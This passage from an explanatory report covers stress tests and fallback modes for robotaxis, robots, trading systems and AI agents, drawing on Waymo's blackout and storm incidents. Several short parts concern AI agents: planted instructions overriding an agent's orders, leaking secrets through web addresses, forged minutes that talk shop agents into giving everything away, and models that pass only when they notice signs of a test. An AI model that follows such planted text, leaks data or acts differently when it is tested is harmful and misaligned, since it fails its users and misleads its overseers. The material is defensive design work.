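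Kaur nevertheless defends clean results as useful evidence against common failures, and wants other kinds of evidence for the rarest ones. That seems right, and it suggests combining stress tests with other data to estimate risk. The test can show how often the system fails once a blackout has begun, while the electricity company's records show how often blackouts begin. After ten clean simulated blackouts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% per blackout. If the city has a large blackout every two years, the fleet could still fail as often as about once in eight years. This estimate depends on how realistic the simulated blackouts are, and a city may find it too imprecise to be of much use.

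Finding a weakness takes much less evidence. As with the forged minutes in the newsroom, one case is enough, whatever the rate.

### A checklist for an outside reviewer

Reviewers often lack the basic numbers. In a preliminary look at nine public documents on leading AI models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on each other.

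A reviewer should also ask whether the test can detect a known fault, a check that researchers call a positive control. For the delivery robot, the team could repeat the crowd test with the original fallback, which left the robot blocking the pavement for too long when six people stood around it. If the old fallback now passes, the test has become too easy, and a pass for the new one is only weak evidence that it works.

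Any entry in the right-hand column is a reason to reject the claimed pass. Rejection means the evidence doesn't support the claim, but the system may still be safe.

| What to ask for | Reject the claimed pass if |
|---|---|
| Limits with a date before the first run | The company chose or loosened a limit after seeing results |
| Every run, including discarded ones | Runs are missing, or the reason for discarding them came later |
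| The people and organisations in the test | Operators had no other work, or the test left out someone whose delay could cause the harm |
| Results on both sides of the failure threshold | The company claims to know the threshold but never reached a failure |
| The worst run, the people affected and the recovery time | The company offers only an average |
| The number of independent trials and the upper bound | The pass depends on counting cars in one outage, or attempts by one attacker, as independent |
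| A positive control | The test also passes a system with a known fault |
| A comparison of simulated people with real ones | Nobody made one, or correcting for the gap would push the result past the limit |
| What volunteers and operators knew | They knew the date and the stressor, and the claim is about a surprise |
| Runs of an AI model with and without signs of a test | The model meets the limit only when the signs are present, or only when they are absent |
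| Version numbers in the test and in service | They differ, and nobody repeated the affected tests |
| Who chose the scenarios and judged unclear runs | The company did both, and no outsider can examine the records |

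## Turning results into fallback modes

When a system fails a test, the company can try to make it withstand more pressure, or it can add a fallback mode that makes the system do less before the pressure becomes too great. Fleet B needs a fallback mode because it went from 2 blocked lanes to 140 in a single step in the simulated blackout.

### From a finding to a rule

A design rule for a fallback mode specifies what triggers it, what the system then does, who may override it, when normal service returns and which tests the team must repeat. The table gives a rule for fleet B. Here and below, figures without a named source are assumptions.

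| Part of the rule | Fleet B in a blackout |
|---|---|
| Trigger | 20% of junctions have no power |
| Reduced behaviour | Cars accept no new trips, finish current ones where the route is open, and park off the main roads |
| Who may override it | The duty manager may start it early, but may end it early only if the city's emergency centre agrees |
| Condition for return | For 30 minutes, fewer than 5% of junctions have had no power and no request has waited more than a minute |
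| Retest | Repeat the blackout at every step, then restore the power and bring the fleet back |

The trigger comes well before the failure threshold because a fleet takes time to react. Suppose the blackout spreads by ten percentage points every 20 minutes, and the company needs 20 minutes to get enough cars off the main roads. The last level that fleet B passed was 30%, so the company has to act at 20%.

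Service returns at 5% rather than 20%. If it stopped and returned at the same level, flickering power might make the fleet stop and restart several times in an hour.

The duty manager can start the fallback alone because a needless start mostly costs fares. Ending it also requires a second person, from outside the company, because ending it wrongly could put 300 cars back on dark streets.

The conditions companies set for returning to service are often vague. When Waymo paused its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026, it said in its app that it would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast is clear" (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). Two managers could disagree about when that is. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that the pause of 23 November was indefinite. Both decisions may have been sensible,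 but a tester can't check whether a company followed a rule without numbers.

The next table gives one finding and one fallback for each of the five pressures. The newsroom shop was a real trial, and the other findings come from invented examples.

| Pressure | Finding | Fallback | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds | Eight people keep the delivery robot in the middle of the pavement for four minutes | After 15 seconds without an answer, the robot reverses to the wall if the way is clear | The pavement has been clear for a minute |
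| Manipulation | Forged minutes persuade the shop's agents to give everything away | The agents can take orders but cannot change prices | A named manager confirms the change outside the chat |
| False information | One report and two copies of it close Mill Lane on the map | The map marks the closure as unconfirmed, and one car goes to look | The car's pictures settle the question |
| Operator overload | 829 cars saturate 70 operators | The company withdraws 290 cars | Operators have been busy less than half the time for 30 minutes |
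| Unexpected context | Six cars drive the wrong way down Station Road | The first car to find a mismatch pulls over, and the others avoid the street | Someone has corrected the map and checked it on site |

Designers can create fallbacks by adapting safe-failure patterns, which are reusable designs that limit harm when part of a system fails. Every pattern involves a tradeoff, and most also give an attacker or a crowd a new way to interfere with the service.

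### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can prove far more about a short program that only brakes than about a large one that learned to drive, so they can let the large program drive and keep the braking program in reserve. Many times a second, a monitor checks whether the braking program could still stop the robot safely after the next movement. If not, the monitor switches control to the braking program.

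The delivery robot travels at up to 6 km/h, or 1.67 m/s. Suppose the handover takes 0.2 seconds and the brakes slow the robot by 1.5 m/s². It then needs

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 0.33 + 0.93 = 1.26 metres to stop.

If the monitor hands over when a person is one metre away, the robot hits them, even though the simple controller works as its designers proved. On wet paving that halves the braking, the stopping distance grows to about 2.2 metres. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that formal guarantees hold only under their stated assumptions, and that redundant components may share software, calibration or power. For example, if both controllers use the same speed sensor, one bad reading can disable both.

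The company pays for a second controller and, ideally, separate sensors. The robot also becomes slower, because the monitor will sometimes take over when the complex program would have worked safely. Anyone can trigger the handover by stepping in front of the robot, and in a dense crowd the simple controller may run nearly all the time. The team should therefore test how the robot behaves after an hour of simple control as well as after one emergency stop.

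### Reducing service and sorting requests

A fleet can reduce its service in stages. It might first refuse new trips in the affected area, then park its empty cars, and finally end the remaining trips at safe places. Customers lose rides at each stage, possibly on a night when the trains have stopped too.

Waymo scaled back in a similar way on 18 November, but a stalled car blocked traffic on flooded Oak Street, according to Focal News. Halving a fleet halves the number of cars that can get stuck, but it doesn't help a car that is already on a dangerous street. The first stage should therefore remove cars from the most dangerous places instead of thinning the fleet evenly.

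Triage, or sorting requests by urgency, helps operators use their time better. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that poor sorting and queueing may have contributed to the December jams. He says such systems can create delays that grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so operators may have to free particular cars first.

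Suppose five cars are queued at a junction and all request help. If operators answer from the back, no car can move until they reach the front one. Answering the front car first may clear the junction with a single answer, so the software should combine the five requests into one task and put that car first.

Sorting requests by urgency also takes time. If operators spend five seconds on it before each 30-second answer, their workload rises by about a sixth. Software can sort faster, but routine requests still wait longer. Callers may exaggerate, so the company could give priority to calls it has verified as coming from the city's dispatch centre.

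### Keeping cars out of an area

An exclusion zone keeps vehicles away from a fire, a flood or a parade. Its designers have to decide who can create it, how far it extends, what cars already inside should do, and when it expires. The last two are easy to forget. A car that is barred from driving anywhere inside the zone can't leave it, and a zone left in place may keep cars out of a street long after the emergency is over.

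The zone also needs a margin. If the message takes a minute to reach every car, a car travelling at 30 km/h could cover 500 metres before receiving it. If the zone extends only 300 metres from the fire, a car that starts outside it could therefore reach the fire before the instruction arrives.

A recent California law provides for such zones at the request of first responders, according to The Voice of San Francisco. During the blackout, a Waymo car entered an area that firefighters wanted it to avoid. Deputy fire chief Pat Rabbitt told a city hearing that a firefighter had to deal with the car in person (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

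People inside the zone lose access to rides, including those who can't walk out. Cars may also gather at its edge and block roads that fire engines need. An attacker who could create false zones could shut down the service without tampering with any car, so the company should accept zones only through an authenticated channel. Even then, if the rule closes any street with 50 people in it, any group of 50 can close a street by gathering there.

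### Trading halts and kill switches

An exchange can halt trading for everyone, while a kill switch stops one firm's program. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close pauses all US share trading for 15 minutes. The fall after the false tweet of 2013 was less than 1%, far too small to trigger this pause.

A trading halt gives people time to check the news, but it also prevents them from selling, and some may need the money. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, which can trigger it. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The market closed early twice in the first week, and the authorities suspended the rule. Many observers suspected that the rule had made people hurry to sell, though prices might have fallen anyway.

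A kill switch for a trading program should first block new orders, then cancel those waiting in the market, show a human what the firm still owns, and stay on until someone with authority releases it. It must also run outside the trading program, since a program stuck in a loop may never read an instruction to stop.

Stopping a trading program halfway can be expensive. Suppose it has bought $10 million of shares and is selling futures (contracts to sell later at a fixed price) to protect against a fall in their value. If the kill switch stops it when only half the shares are protected, a further 2% fall costs the firm $100,000 on the unprotected half. The switch could still allow orders that reduce the risk, provided that a separate program determines which orders qualify.

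Attackers can exploit a simple trigger. If the switch acts after a loss of $200,000, a competitor who can briefly push down the price can force the firm out of the market for the afternoon. The firm can make this harder by adding a trigger that depends on its own behaviour, such as an unusual number of orders per minute, and by keeping the exact limits secret.

### Waiting for independent confirmation

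A company can avoid many false alarms by waiting for a second source before it acts. The table applies the earlier Mill Lane figures to 1,000 days, with the street closed on 10 of them.

| Rule | Real closures accepted | False closures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one report | 8.0 | 49.5 |
| Wait for two independent reports | 6.4 | 2.5 |

Requiring a second report eliminates 47 false closures but misses 1.6 more real ones. This is worthwhile if a missed closure means a short detour, but not if it means driving into a trench.

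The company can limit the harm by taking small, reversible steps while it waits. Its cars can avoid Mill Lane at once, as long as it doesn't tell passengers or other companies that the street is closed. It can then send one car to check the street, or call the highways office on a number it already had. A number given in the report wouldn't help, because if the report is fake, an impostor could answer.

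An attacker can overload the check by reporting 30 streets at once, or send false denials to keep cars in a dangerous street. An authenticated order from a fire officer should take effect immediately and be confirmed afterwards.

### AI agents that can only read

An AI agent in read-only mode can look things up and draft replies, but can't send messages, spend money or change records. A suspected planted instruction or the loss of the log of the agent's actions might trigger this mode.

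The restriction has to apply to the agent's tools, because a planted instruction can override the company's instruction not to send anything. A better design is to withdraw the passwords that allow changes, queue the agent's proposed actions and have a person approve each one. Normal operation resumes after someone has found the suspicious text and removed it from the agent's notes, where it could otherwise cause the same problem again.

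Read-only operation needs staff to review the actions the agent proposes. If the agent proposes 200 an hour and each takes a minute to review, the company needs at least four reviewers, who can become overloaded just like the robotaxi operators. Read-only operation also doesn't prevent every kind of harm. An agent can still leak a secret by including it in the address of a web page it opens, so the fallback should block outside requests too. The agent can also leave an important email out of a summary, as in the contest with the contract deadline.

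An attacker might trigger this fallback on purpose by sending a company's support desk messages that each contain a crude planted instruction. Even if none of these instructions fooled the agent, customers would wait hours for refunds because a person would have to approve each one. The company can limit the damage by restricting only the conversation that contains the suspicious text, unless the text has reached notes that other conversations share.

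### When stopping is dangerous

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure what to do. That is a reasonable default for one car on a quiet street, but not for every car in every situation.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. The international classification puts an automated system in level 4 if it can reach such a condition without human help, and in level 3 if it relies on a person to take over. Smith writes that a car that waits for help in an active lane, in a way no human driver would, arguably belongs in level 3. A company that wants to advertise level 4 would then need a better fallback than waiting there.

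Leaving the lane can be far worse. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. The software had mistaken the crash for a side collision. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to Cyprus Mail.

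Pulling over after a crash is usually good advice, because a stopped car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The fallback was harmful here because the car misjudged its situation. A safer rule would keep the car still after any contact with a person until someone has looked underneath. But applying that rule to every bump could leave a car on a railway crossing because of a scraped bumper. A test of this fallback therefore has to include crashes that the sensors misread, with a dummy under the car.

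*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can also be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone. A two-legged robot falls over if the stop cuts its power. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, it releases about 470 joules, as much as a ten-kilogram suitcase falling almost five metres.

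Such a robot could first freeze its arms, then crouch, and cut the power only once it is on the ground. This prevents most falls, but if it takes two seconds, a person's hand stays in the robot's grip two seconds longer. Designers can make the grip release separately, though a robot carrying a heavy box over someone's feet should not drop it. Anyone who pushes the emergency button needs to know which of these things it does.

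The table compares three responses for a robotaxi. These are judgements, and a test could overturn them for a particular vehicle.

| Situation | Stop at once | Continue slowly | Clear the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person may be under the car | Best, until someone has looked | Could drag the person | Could drag the person |
| Sensors have failed in slow traffic | Usually best | Dangerous without another way to see | Only if a separate sensor shows a clear path |
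| One traffic light is dark | Blocks the junction | Best, taking turns with other cars | Unnecessary |
| Lights are dark across the city | Blocks many junctions at once | Good for cars with passengers | Best for empty cars with parking nearby |
| Water is rising | May leave the car in deep water | Risky if the depth is unknown | Best before the water arrives |
| The car is on fire | Best, with the doors unlocked | Keeps passengers in danger | Only to get out of a tunnel |

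Even a short drive to safety can be impossible in heavy traffic. During the blackout, Waymo's chief executive wrote to the mayor that, given the congestion, pulling over could be better than returning to base, Mass Transit reports. A widely shared video showed chaos outside a Waymo depot, where cars sat with their lights blinking. A plan to clear the road should include enough kerbside parking for the fleet, because the depot may be full or hard to reach.

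A parked electric car isn't safe everywhere either. During the November storm, San Francisco fire officials warned electric vehicle owners that saltwater flooding could cause fires, according to Focal News. On 4 July 2026, a Waymo car caught fire after driving over fireworks, though no one was hurt (The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Waymo tells passengers in a car that can't proceed to stay seated with their seatbelts on, but lets them use their own judgement and leave. In a fire, it should tell them to get out.

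### What Waymo changed after the blackout

Waymo's cars asked for confirmation at some dark traffic signals as a precaution dating from the company's early days. Soon after the blackout, Waymo wrote that this practice had worked in smaller outages and that it was now adapting it to its larger fleet. In a filing of 30 January 2026, Waymo said that staff now receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It said staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

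At the city hearing in March, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that once the company has alerted its cars to a regional outage, they don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights at all (Wang). Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company now keeps a line of communication open for large events (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). SFCTA reports that Waymo also told the hearing it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a form of triage.

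These changes target the requests that overloaded the operators. If cars stop sending them, the company may not need hundreds of extra operators. But the blackout message has to reach the cars, and Smith notes that a power cut could also take down wireless communications, and remote assistance with them. Each car should therefore be able to recognise a blackout on its own, for example after passing three dark signals in a row.

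The change also removes a human check at junctions that may need one. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions that evening, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal. Testers should put an officer at some of the dark junctions and count how often the car obeys the officer.

Waymo was less open about what had happened. In January it withheld the number of stalled cars and a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A judge reprimanded the company for claiming that the number of stops was a trade secret (The Voice of San Francisco). Three weeks after making that claim, it published the number but reserved the right to keep such figures confidential in its quarterly reports. At the hearing, it also declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic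 and when it would be able to answer faster.

Later events give only indirect evidence on whether the changes worked. The jam on 4 July 2026 tested the company's wider emergency response, but the cars got stuck in heavy traffic rather than at dark traffic signals, so we can learn little from it about the new software.

Waymo seems to have learned from the November storms to stop earlier. On 18 November, it suspended service only after cars had got stuck. For the storm five days later, the mayor announced the night before that Waymo had agreed to pause service before the heavy rain and unusually high tides arrived (St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Wanting to avoid another embarrassing week may have mattered as much as any new procedure.

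Ordinary incidents have continued. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, summarises a Fast Company investigation, which found that San Francisco's emergency department recorded dozens of robotaxi incidents a month. According to the investigation, the mayor's office considers robotaxis good in normal conditions but unreliable in unusual ones, and the city now uses geofences to keep them out of large events. This fallback, imposed by the city itself, suggests that officials aren't yet convinced by the cars. Judging whether the cars have improved would require the number of incidents per trip.

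A direct test would compare the number of requests per dark signal before and after the change. Waymo could run it in simulation with the routes from 20 December and publish both numbers.

### How many cars to withdraw

The queueing formula for overloaded operators also gives a safe fleet size. While nobody has to wait, each of *N* cars sends a request every *T* + *s* minutes and occupies an operator for *s* minutes, so *Ns* / (*T* + *s*) operators are busy on average. If the company wants at most a share *u* of its *c* operators to be busy, the largest fleet is

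*N* = *uc*(*T* + *s*) / *s*.

If each car goes five minutes between requests and each answer takes 0.5 minutes, 70 operators who are busy at most 70% of the time can support 0.7 × 70 × 5.5 / 0.5 = 539 cars. A company with 829 cars on the road must withdraw 290 of them before the operators are saturated.

| Time between requests | Fleet limit, 30-second answers | Fleet limit, one-minute answers |
|---|---|---|
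| 2 min | 245 | 147 |
| 5 min | 539 | 294 |
| 10 min | 1,029 | 539 |
| 20 min | 2,009 | 1,029 |

If answers take a minute, the limit at five minutes between requests falls to 294 cars and the company has to withdraw 535. If the new software halves how often the cars ask, the limit with 30-second answers rises to 1,029 and all 829 can stay. Like the earlier calculation, this one does not reconstruct the blackout.

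The 30% reserve allows for bad estimates. With 539 cars, the operators become saturated only when an answer takes about 45 seconds instead of 30. The reserve also absorbs some bunching of requests, but not requests from every car at once.

The company has to withdraw cars fast enough to keep up with the emergency. Suppose each of 829 cars asks for help every eight minutes, which keeps the operators about 70% busy, and this interval then shrinks by one minute every ten minutes until it reaches five. If the company parks about ten cars a minute from the start, the operators stay close to 70% busy throughout. If it waits half an hour and then parks cars at the same rate, the operators are saturated for at least ten minutes.

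A car counts as withdrawn only when it has parked. A car that takes 15 minutes to drive to a depot sends nearly three more requests on the way, so parking in the nearest legal space may be better. Cars with passengers take longer to withdraw. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Cooper said Waymo did not cancel trips immediately during the blackout because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. The company should therefore withdraw empty cars first.

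A fixed staffing ratio is simpler for a regulator to check. One version of the bill SB 1246 would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, according to a California Legislature analysis. The example fleet would need 277 people under that rule. That is more than enough if each car requests help every five minutes, since an operator who is busy 70% of the time can support 7.7 cars with 30-second answers and 4.2 with one-minute answers. If each car requests help every two minutes and each answer takes a minute, an operator can support only 2.1 cars, so one person for every three cars would be too few.

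Some cars still can't drive away after a remote operator answers, so they need a person on site. A later version of the bill would have required technicians to arrive within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time (California Legislature). Cyprus Mail reports that Koopman and Cummings want extra permit conditions once a fleet exceeds a certain size. One of those conditions could require the company to demonstrate the withdrawal in a timed test.

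Pranksters could also trigger the withdrawal. On an ordinary evening, 829 cars that each send a request every 20 minutes produce about 40 requests a minute, and 70 operators reach 70% use at 98 requests a minute. About 60 people could push the whole fleet into its fallback if each stood in front of a car and made it send a request once a minute. If the company withdrew cars only from the streets where the requests came from, the rest of the city would keep its service.

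### Retesting the fallback

A fallback that works well in a blackout can still cause trouble if it starts on an ordinary day. Suppose a city has one large blackout every two years, and the trigger goes off by mistake on 1% of other days. There would be about seven false alarms for every real one, and a manager who has overridden those seven may also override the real one. The team can check the trigger by replaying three years of recorded days. If it never goes off by mistake, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 0.3% a day, or about two false alarms per blackout, assuming the days are independent.

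The team should also test what happens if the trigger fails. In one run, they could cut off the signal data just before the blackout. If the software treats missing data as "no dark junctions", the fallback never starts. A second trigger based on how busy the operators are could catch this, since their workload would soon rise.

Next, the team tries to abuse the fallback. Two volunteers can stand in front of the delivery robot that reverses to the wall, then follow it as it reverses, to see whether they can herd it down the street. Others can put a pushchair behind it. If the robot detects the pushchair and stays put, it has made the right choice, but the team should record in the results that it blocks the pavement again.

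The team should test the return to service separately. If all 290 withdrawn cars leave their parking spaces at once and each sends a confirmation request, 70 operators need about two minutes to handle the requests, in addition to their other work. Bringing back 50 cars at a time avoids this peak. The team should also test a second power cut when half the cars have returned.

Finally, it should test the fallbacks together. Suppose the blackout rule parks 290 cars at the nearest free kerbs, and a fire then creates an exclusion zone that covers 100 of those spaces. Although each rule passed its own test, together they send 100 cars back into traffic to look for parking, and any that find none send a help request to an operator. A car that has parked legally and isn't in the crew's way should therefore stay where it is, unless a firefighter asks for it to move.
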